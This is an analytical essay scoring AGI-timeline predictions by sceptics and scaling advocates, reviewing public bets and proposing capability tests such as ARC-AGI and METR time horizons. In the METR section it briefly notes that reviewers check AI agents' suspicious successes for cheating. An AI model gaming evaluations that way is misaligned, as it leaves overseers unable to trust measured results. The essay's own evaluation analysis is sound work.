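Some predictions are too vague to score, and the scorer should leave them out rather than count them as failures. In December 2022, Marcus predicted in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4* that GPT-4 would be "a bull in a china shop", hard to control and prone to stupid errors. Almost any model makes some stupid errors, so he needed to say how many. This was one of seven predictions that he repeated, nearly unchanged, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*.

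A correct prediction is only weak evidence for one camp's view if the other camp expected the same outcome. The scorer should therefore estimate what probability an informed opponent would have given that outcome at the time of the prediction.

The table applies these rules to twelve well-known statements. Elon Musk runs the AI developer xAI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

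| Speaker and date | Statement | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sceptics** | | |
| LeCun, January 2022 | No language model will learn from text that an object on a table moves with the table | Wrong |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns | Heavily hedged; wrong if he meant that gains would soon fade |
| Chollet, June 2024 | Scaling up language models will not solve the ARC puzzles | Right about pretraining alone, wrong if reasoning models count |
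| Marcus, New Year 2025 | No system will do more than four of ten set tasks by the end of 2025 | Right |
| LeCun, December 2025 | Scaling language models will never lead to superintelligence | No deadline |
| Marcus, late 2025 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| **Scaling advocates** | | |
| Cotra, 2020 | Even chance of transformative AI by about 2050 | Open; she moved the date to about 2040 in 2022 |
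| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human, "probably" around the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | Open, and he gave no probability |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong by the deadline; true at Anthropic by January 2026 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Open, with a few months left |
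| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | AI takes over AI research during 2027 (the *AI 2027* scenario) | Open; events are running behind the scenario |

These statements are a poor sample because they are famous. Counting each side's correct predictions would also be misleading, because the totals don't show who understood the technology better. If two people make a prediction every January and AGI arrives in the tenth year, the one who always said it would not arrive that year has been right nine times and wrong once, and the one who always said it would has the reverse record.

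### The sceptics' record

LeCun's clearest failed prediction is from a January 2022 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. That prediction was specific enough to test, and by 2023 language models could answer the question. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he said that trying to reach superintelligence by training up language models is "just never going to work". Because this claim has no deadline, it can never be confirmed, although events could still prove it wrong.

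The title of Marcus's best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), makes a stronger claim than its text. The essay argues that the measures that improve with scale, such as predicting the next word, do not capture genuine comprehension. This claim is about whether the gains will be enough, and it has no date. The essay also says that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". Four years of rising scores count against that, but if "perhaps" is read as a 30% probability, the forecast's squared error is only 0.09.

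Marcus's yearly predictions are easier to score. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he sorted them by confidence and admitted earlier mistakes, including being "flat out wrong about investors". A year later he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, about the score to expect from a well-calibrated forecaster who is 95% sure of each. But most scaling advocates would also have predicted some of the items on the list, such as continued copyright lawsuits and hallucinations, and AI replacing less than 10% of the workforce. Even "no AGI in 2025" contradicted Musk's prediction but not Amodei's, which was for a later date.

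Forecasters also grade their own predictions generously. Marcus judged that all seven of his main predictions for 2024 were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for o3. A critic whom Marcus asked to mark the same seven gave him 3.25. They disagreed, for example, about whether 2024 had brought a "massive advance". Marcus had tied this to the release of GPT-5, which did not come out that year, while the critic counted the first reasoning models. Deciding in advance what would count as a massive advance would have prevented this argument. A scorer from each camp should also mark the list separately.

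Chollet changed his mind fastest. He had argued that larger language models would not solve his ARC puzzles, and for four years the results supported him, with scores rising only from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute. Chollet immediately wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024). He also classed o3 as a different kind of system, one that uses a neural network to guide a search over possible programs. Most scaling advocates count reasoning at run time as part of the current paradigm, so by their definition his prediction was wrong.

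### The scaling advocates' record

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined Amodei's prediction about code in the most detail. It interpreted him charitably, as speaking only about Anthropic's own code. About seven months after the prediction, it estimated that AI wrote around half of the code Anthropic merged into its shared code bases, and 90% on only a minority of teams. Amodei nevertheless said the prediction was "absolutely true" within the company, then added that it held on many teams but "not uniformly".

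In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). If both accounts are right, Anthropic passed 90% between seven and ten months after the prediction, one to four months later than Amodei had forecast. His more hedged statement, that AI might write essentially all code within twelve months, came true at Anthropic on time. Neither prediction came true across the whole software industry. Amodei said in the same month that the industry might still be six to twelve months from AI handling most of the work.

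Redwood Research reads Amodei's original wording as about a 65% chance within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42. It estimates that someone who doubted the prediction would have gained a little over one bit on Amodei (a likelihood ratio slightly above 2), which is a modest penalty for him. The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to progress, because AI can easily produce a lot of low-value code. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI writes 90% of the code.

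Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI matters more. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected systems matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research knows of no other AI company with an official timeline. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is impressive evidence for one discipline, but the forecast covers most disciplines. Anyone scoring the forecast should decide now when "early 2027" ends, perhaps on 31 March.

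A forecast that misses its deadline can still be better than a rival forecast. The commentator Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, which scores statements from both camps, marks his prediction as false. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one by 2040. OpenAI solved one in September 2026, nine months after McLau's deadline and more than thirteen years before the experts'.

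Kokotajlo's team checks *AI 2027* by comparing the speed of events with the speed in the scenario. In 2026, the team estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, held up well, but the section on mid-2026 did not, because China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described and the public was much less concerned about AI than the team had expected. Measuring speed gives partial credit for events that happen late, which suits a scenario. But the team has dropped older items, such as the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, from the comparison. The score should keep counting them, since it otherwise reflects only the predictions that remain.

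### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The most detailed public bet between the camps, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dates from 30 December 2024. In it, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, set ten tasks for AI. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Each has also promised to donate his own stake if he wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities.

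A panel of judges, chosen by mutual agreement and given wide discretion, will decide whether a task is feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work per task. Some tailoring to a task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems are not. None of the tasks involves physical action.

| Task | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about plot and characters | Plausible, unconfirmed |
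| 2. Do the same for new novels, beyond the literal text | Probably met |
| 3. Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Plausible, unconfirmed |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Met for some games only |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Plausible, unconfirmed |
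| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description | Unclear, because "bug-free" is hard to establish |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Not met |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not met |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed |
| 10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably met |

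Two tasks have probably been met, but the judges have yet to rule on any. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, AI could "perhaps" do the reading task at the end of 2025 but could do fewer than four of the ten tasks. Since then, AI has progressed fastest in mathematics. A computer has checked the millions of lines in the Riemann proof, but the tenth task, as amended, requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. It is less clear whether the ninth task has been met. Few discoveries have a stronger claim to be Nobel-calibre than that proof, but an expert guided the models for months.

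The evidence on games is mixed. GPT-6 Astra solved unfamiliar puzzle games almost perfectly with one harness and much less well with another. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published two months before Astra's release, reports that AI struggled to learn a complex board game by playing it repeatedly.

At odds of ten to one, Brundage needed to be at least 91% sure of winning for the bet to be fair to him. An early forecast on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%. He still wins if AI fails two of the ten tasks. If it fails both the book and the screenplay, it has to pass all eight others. Assuming those eight are independent, he would have to be about 99% sure of each to have a 91% chance of winning.

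The result may also be less informative than the two men hoped. Both said that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Fewer than eight would be only weak evidence against it, because a system could do most paid work without being able to write a prize-winning book. Suppose Brundage has a 20% chance of winning if the scaling view is right and a 2% chance if the sceptical view is right. A win for Brundage would then multiply the odds on the scaling view by 10, while a win for Marcus would multiply them by only 0.82.

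### Other bets

Marcus has tried to bet with Musk at least twice. In 2022 Musk tweeted that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged him in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. After Musk's 2024 prediction, Marcus wrote *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, which relayed an investor's offer to raise the stakes to $10 million. Musk accepted neither bet. His silence is weak evidence about his beliefs, since $10 million means little to him, but Marcus's side would have won the 2024 bet.

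Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who doubted short timelines, offered an even-odds bet in 2022 that no more than one of seven events would happen before 2026. The list in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* includes high scores on mathematics and programming tests, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that washes and stacks dishes, and a Tesla that drives itself with very few major mistakes. The mathematics score and the Olympiad gold were both achieved in time, so they lost unless a judge reads the conditions very strictly. Between 2023 and 2025, Besiroglu still moved his forecast for AGI to a later date, which is consistent with the loss if, like Erdil, he doubts that benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI.

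Some bets that look relevant are about the economy rather than AI capability. In one, Remmelt bet $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus (not Gary Marcus) that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Those odds imply a 16.7% chance of a crash. Revenue grew so fast that Marcus asked for payment before the deadline.

### Ten predictions for 2026

Short-term predictions with probabilities are much easier to learn from. In January 2026 a blogger at Planned Obsolescence (2026) named two tasks in each of five fields, one they gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and one they gave it about a 20% chance of doing. The post *Hurtling through 2026* scores all ten predictions as of 13 August, with help from two AI models.

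| Field | 80% task | 20% task |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph: close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry: not done |
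| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make a text game as good as a named classic: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

It is unclear whether the prediction about the journal paper has been beaten, because AI systems had found the proofs, but several people doubted that the systems could explain the proofs well enough to write the paper alone. The blogger had mainly been thinking of the mathematics and considers the prediction "beaten in spirit".

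The blogger concludes that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but the count alone does not show this. The ten probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of December. If each event had a constant chance of happening on any day, about 3.7 should have happened by mid-August, and between two and four did. The case for faster progress depends on how decisively AI succeeded in mathematics and on the fact that a separate forecast of the time horizon on software tasks looked too low by March.

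The differences between fields matter more for the dispute about methods. AI progress in mathematics ran well ahead of the predictions, while progress in logistics was roughly on track and AI had still not clearly organised a birthday party. LeCun and Marcus would expect this pattern if current methods work best where a computer can check the answer, but two logistics tasks are thin evidence for that. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

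### Forecasters who revise their dates

Few famous people in AI give precise dates and then update them. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collects forecasts from people who do. They forecast roughly the same milestone, which is when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Between 2023 and early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated moved their date earlier.

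These people read each other's work and react to the same releases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently. FutureSearch also notes that good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, but is sure that next month's models will raise this to 40%, should already say 40%. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that a forecaster is reacting too slowly. The reversals of 2025 and 2026 could be honest responses to mixed news or overreactions to the latest release.

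Kokotajlo's team publishes its model as well as its predicted dates. In mid-2026 it estimated when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers. It used three indicators: time horizons, revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers' work. With Kokotajlo's own inputs, the three results nearly agreed, and he became slightly more confident. The three results are not independent, because he chose the inputs for all of them.

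The team also clarified its question. Its dates now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Previously, the members had not agreed on whether to allow for one. The new question is better suited to a dispute about methods, but the new dates aren't directly comparable with the old ones, and nobody will be able to score the new dates if governments do intervene.

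### Dates that recede

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested sceptics' common joke that AGI is always twenty years away. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala suggested that this distance is convenient because it is near enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to be embarrassed soon.

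Armstrong and Sotala's data have serious limits. The predictions were ones people had published since 1950, and someone who expects AI within their career is more likely to publish a date than someone who expects it in two centuries. Armstrong and Sotala also had to reduce loosely worded statements to a single year. They reported that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, but Katja Grace later found an error in that comparison.

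People can keep pushing back their predicted date for AGI in good faith. For example, someone who thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year gives it a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. If it has not arrived a decade later, they will still say it has a 50% chance of arriving within the next 20 years, without having changed their mind. The belief can still lose credibility, because it implies only a 12.5% chance of 60 years without AGI.

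Recent forecasts partly break the pattern. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts had moved from mid-century towards the near term over about five years, so the predicted wait shrank by much more than the time that had passed. But the median expert LEAP asked in 2026 gave the year 2050, 24 years later.

### Moved targets and refined claims

Each camp accuses the other of changing its claims to avoid admitting it was wrong. Marcus is the usual example among sceptics. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), he wrote that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI, and he told *Communications of the ACM* that his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not get us to AGI. The essay did make that claim. But he also hinted in it that progress was about to slow, which has proved much less accurate, and he no longer mentions that hint. The word "pure" also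 lets him treat any system trained by reinforcement learning as an exception.

Scaling advocates have benefited from the same ambiguity. In 2022 many of them used "scaling" to mean larger networks and more text. When reasoning models produced the next big gains, advocates counted those gains as scaling too. Neither side had said beforehand whether such models would support its view.

LeCun has kept his conclusion and now lists more methods that he says will not help. In 2022 he said that the best AI systems had less common sense than a house cat, and by late 2025 he was describing dog-level intelligence as the hardest problem. His 2025 statement explicitly covers synthetic data, human feedback and new forms of reinforcement learning. His position could therefore be wrong in more ways than one about text alone, so it is not a retreat. But he has never publicly set a test for dog-level intelligence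 that a language model could pass, and nobody can score his prediction until he does.

A narrower claim counts as a refinement if the speaker made it before the result that challenged the original claim and it still rules something out. The sceptics' exception for fields with checkable answers meets both conditions fairly well. At New Year 2025, long before the proofs of 2026, Marcus suggested that models might become "quite good" where developers can create high-quality synthetic data, but improve only incrementally on GPT-4 elsewhere. He gave this low confidence, so he deserves limited credit. The prediction of incremental improvement elsewhere is easier to prove wrong, and it looks doubtful if it covers playing unfamiliar games.

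Advocates who postpone their dates should face the same test. Kokotajlo passes it reasonably well. When critics pointed out in late 2025 that his dates had slipped, he replied that they were already later than 2027 when *AI 2027* came out, Transformer reports. The team had published those later dates, although the scenario's title gave most readers a different impression. Amodei's case is less clear. In January 2026 he predicted Nobel-level performance across several fields within one to two years, so by January 2028 at the latest, while Anthropic's official forecast ends in early 2027. He can still call the later date a refinement if he says how likely he now considers the earlier date before that date passes.

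## Choosing capability tests that separate the two views

A capability test can help settle the dispute about methods only if the two views implied clearly different probabilities for its result beforehand. Another rise in benchmark scores, with the likelihood ratio of 1.06 calculated earlier, hardly qualifies. It would take about 26 independent rises to shift the odds as much as one result that is four times as likely on one view as on the other. Tests on which the camps expect different results also tend to have a high value of discrimination (VOD).

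### Falling loss and saturated benchmarks

Both camps expect the pretraining loss to keep falling, so another fall does little to show which is right. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed that a key pretraining metric had fallen to 0.732 in an unreleased model, and warned that AI might greatly speed up the development of its successors as early as 2027, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). But a sceptic who expects gains to continue without ever reaching transformative capability would also have predicted a better metric. A stall would be more informative. If the chance of improvement is 95% on the scaling view and 90% on the sceptical one, an improvement multiplies the odds on scaling by only 1.06, whereas a stall (5% against 10%) would halve them.

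Hard exams have the same problem. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest tier, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, leaves slightly more room for improvement. Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) and reported a best score of 8%. Sarma and colleagues give 37% for Gemini 3 Pro about a year later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 74.2% for Fable 5.2, but the model used tools, so that score is not strictly comparable with the others.

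These results show that current methods can answer such questions. The same tests now do little to separate the two views, because a model at 98% has little room to improve, and a further rise on Humanity's Last Exam is likely under both views.

### RAND's proposal

Sarma and colleagues propose testing models whose training runs cost $10 billion or more for three abilities: reasoning about problems unlike the training data, working out causes, and completing multistep tasks over long periods. If the models do these things robustly, that would significantly support the scaling view. If performance plateaus or stays brittle despite the extra compute, that would strengthen the case for a new architecture.

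These are the right abilities to check, but the proposal needs more detail to be usable. Developers publish little about their training runs, so outsiders may not know when a model has crossed the $10 billion threshold. A practical substitute is to run the same test on successive models from each developer. The proposal also needs a pass mark for "robust" and a date. The RAND team acknowledges a deeper problem: nobody can reliably tell real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation, where a model blends similar examples it has already seen. Elsewhere the team suggests a more concrete trigger, which is that planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself.

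### ARC-AGI

Chollet's ARC-AGI series is the best-known test of solving unfamiliar problems. The puzzles require only basic knowledge that people have without schooling, so a model gains little by recalling facts. In the first two versions, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In the third version, Chollet (2026) replaced these puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC-AGI-3 also tests causal reasoning, because players learn the rules by acting and watching what changes.

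On the sceptical side, Chollet had said that scaling up language models would not solve the first version. At the end of 2025, after a year of reasoning models, ARC Prize (2025) still thought that AGI would need new ideas. ARC Prize (2026) launched the third version in March 2026 and presented it as evidence of a gap between AI that follows instructions and AI that can "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt in unfamiliar situations". The scaling view implies that general-purpose models would close such a gap without a redesign.

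OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark in December 2024. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on the second version's private puzzles. It also highlights refinement loops, in which a program proposes a solution, then repeatedly checks and improves it.

Models took the least time to beat the third version, ARC-AGI-3. The best model scored 0.26% at launch. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and found that models often understood the immediate effect of an action but formed a wrong idea of how the game worked. By September, GPT-6 Astra had an almost perfect score in the harness that preserved its hidden reasoning.

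In the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than a person, because it would explore less cleverly.

The harness is the main confounder. In July, before Astra's release, a system called Tycho had already scored 100% on the public games, for $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Part of the credit belongs to Tycho's designers, who built in a procedure for writing a model of each game as a program and trying to falsify it. Astra's results also depend on the harness. In the standard one, it scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it used. In a harness that preserved its reasoning, it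 scored at least 96.7% at every setting. This suggests that Astra could work out the rules well enough but had trouble retaining what it had already learned.

The games also have deterministic rules and fixed goals, and ARC Prize said at launch, before this result, that saturating the test would not prove AGI. The result is strong evidence against the claim that current methods can't handle unfamiliar problems at all, but weak evidence about whether they can handle open-ended ones. Models may well start near zero on a fourth version too, but that will mean little if the designers discard any type of puzzle that current models can solve. The time models take to reach the human level will be a better guide.

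### METR's time horizon

To measure time horizons, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. The usual form assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of the human time:

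P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and an invented β of 1, an agent would complete 10-hour tasks 80% of the time and 4.4-hour tasks 90% of the time, but it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

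METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and that the pace may have sped up to every four months in 2024. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the pace in the November 2026 update, it will grow from about a working week to a working month (167 hours) around July 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in the summer of 2028. At the old seven-month pace, it would reach those lengths in early 2028 and early 2030.

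People on the scaling side rely heavily on this trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Sceptics who expected a plateau by now were wrong. But some sceptics make an exception for work that a computer can check, and METR's tasks are mostly of that kind. Those sceptics have no reason to predict a plateau here, so the ordinary trend does little to distinguish their view from a scaling advocate's.

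#### Measurement limits

Long tasks are scarce. METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) points out that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. METR has since added much longer tasks.

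Two independent checks suggest that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still change if METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

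The other check showed that equal multiples of human time don't always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, instead of using the standard assumption that equal multiples of time add equal difficulty. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend therefore overstated progress while models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, but the relationship is close to the standard assumption at the task lengths that matter now.

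#### Clean and messy work

A version of the measure based on messier work would separate the camps better. METR's usual tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. In its earlier research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR scored the overall quality of the work instead of using an automatic check. The November update added some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

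Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap by comparing benchmark-based horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models of early September, Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

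These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general capability index, since METR had not measured them directly. Researchers may also assign tasks that nobody could complete. If 15% of assignments were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With the curve above, this alone would cut the measured 80% horizon to a quarter of its true length.

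A 33-fold gap, if real, is about five doublings, so horizons in real work would be about 18 months behind those on benchmarks if both grow at the same rate. The scaling view implies that this lag will stay roughly stable, whereas the sceptical view implies that the gap will keep widening because training improves performance on checkable work more than on other work. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. That favours the sceptical view, but four months of data from one company is weak evidence. A better test would have outside experts grade a fixed set of messy tasks twice a year.

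### Consistency across repeats and variants

An employer needs to know how often a worker fails at things they can usually do. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested this in AI models with 544 questions that are easy for people. They built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Kelly's team argues that ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model can perform at its best and hide how poorly it can perform at its worst.

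Sceptics have long predicted that language models will remain prone to foolish errors, while scaling advocates expect error rates to fall with each generation. Both can cite the 86% figure as support, because it is a single measurement and their predictions are about how error rates change over time.

A drop of this size suggests that the model's errors are slips scattered over many questions, though harder variants could account for some of the drop. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions would still score 97% on repeated tries, while one whose errors were independent slips would get five tries in a row right 86% of the time (0.97⁵). Scattered slips are relatively easy to fix, because a system that answers three times and takes the majority would be right 99.7% of the time if the slips are independent.

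Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. This fits LeCun's doubts about how well models understand the physical world better than it fits the broader claim that models are unreliable. But the errors could also come from a weak image-reading component, which developers could improve without changing much else.

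The most useful follow-up would be to repeat the procedure on new questions with the next two generations of models and report the visual questions separately. People should take the test under the same rule, since they also make mistakes when they answer many easy questions. If consistency rises towards the human level on text but doesn't improve on images, that would support the sceptics' claim about perception and count against their claim about reliability.

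### Learning on the job

New employees usually become more useful over their first three months as they learn from experience. Sutton regards this ability as the main thing language models lack, and Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at zero for long-term memory storage. Scaling advocates expect longer inputs, better notes and perhaps routine updates to the network's parameters to fill this gap.

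The time horizon barely measures this ability. METR's human testers start each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for someone who knows the project. A model could therefore reach a horizon of several months and still work like a new hire, however long it spends on a project.

The evidence so far is indirect and mixed. Astra scored nearly perfectly when its reasoning was preserved, which shows that a model can build on what it learned earlier in a game. Epoch AI's older board-game result suggests otherwise. Neither result covers weeks of varied work.

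A direct test would give the same job for 12 weeks to a system that keeps whatever it learns, an identical copy whose memory the organisers erase every Monday, and a person new to the job. Suppose the share of acceptable work rises from 60% to 75% for the first system, from 60% to 62% for the copy, and from 50% to 80% for the person. The copy's 2-point gain evidently came from slightly easier tasks, and subtracting it leaves about 13 points of learning for the system and 28 for the person. Without the copy, easier tasks or an improvement the developer made halfway through would look like learning. The organisers also have to freeze the software around the model and decide in advance whether notes count as memory, as they do under the rules of the sample question.

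On the scaling view, a system has a good chance of matching the person's improvement by 2028. Most sceptics who stress continual learning would think this unlikely without a new kind of memory. This disagreement makes the test one of the most informative available, and it takes only three months to run.

### Learning from few examples

How efficiently AI appears to learn depends on whether we count the data it was trained on before the test. Astra needed fewer actions than people in the ARC games, but under Chollet's definition of intelligence, the trillions of tokens a language model has already read also count. A child has heard only a tiny fraction of that amount.

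How an AI compares with a person at a game depends heavily on the unit of measurement. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which the blog Planned Obsolescence considers close to a typical ten-year-old's time. The blog argues that compute is the fairest basis for comparison and that the AI is well ahead by that measure. It assumes that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a leading model uses about 4 × 10¹¹ per token, so 50 hours of a child's thinking takes as much compute as about 450 million tokens. But Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, so the comparison could easily favor the child instead.

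Familiarity is another confounder, because a model's training data contains many guides to Pokémon. In the newer game *Slay the Spire 2*, agents with a harness built for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher. A strong player with 50 hours' practice would do far better. But the agents probably had less practice than that, so the comparison isn't quite fair to them.

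A cleaner test would use a skill that did not exist when the model was trained. Organisers could invent a system of insurance rules with many exceptions, show people and models a growing number of decided cases, and count how many cases each needs to get 90% of new ones right. They would keep the rules secret and use a different set for each model. On the scaling view, a model should need about as few cases as a person. A sceptic like Chollet would expect it to need many more, or to fail when the new cases differ from the old ones in more than surface details. Results on ARC have already weakened the second expectation for games with fixed rules, so the test should include cases that require judgement.

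### Paid remote work done end to end

The test closest to the main question is whether AI can do a real job. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and claimed that it handled the most demanding professional work with unmatched accuracy and judgement. In November, Epoch AI gave tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's own capability index, so a top benchmark score did not guarantee acceptable work.

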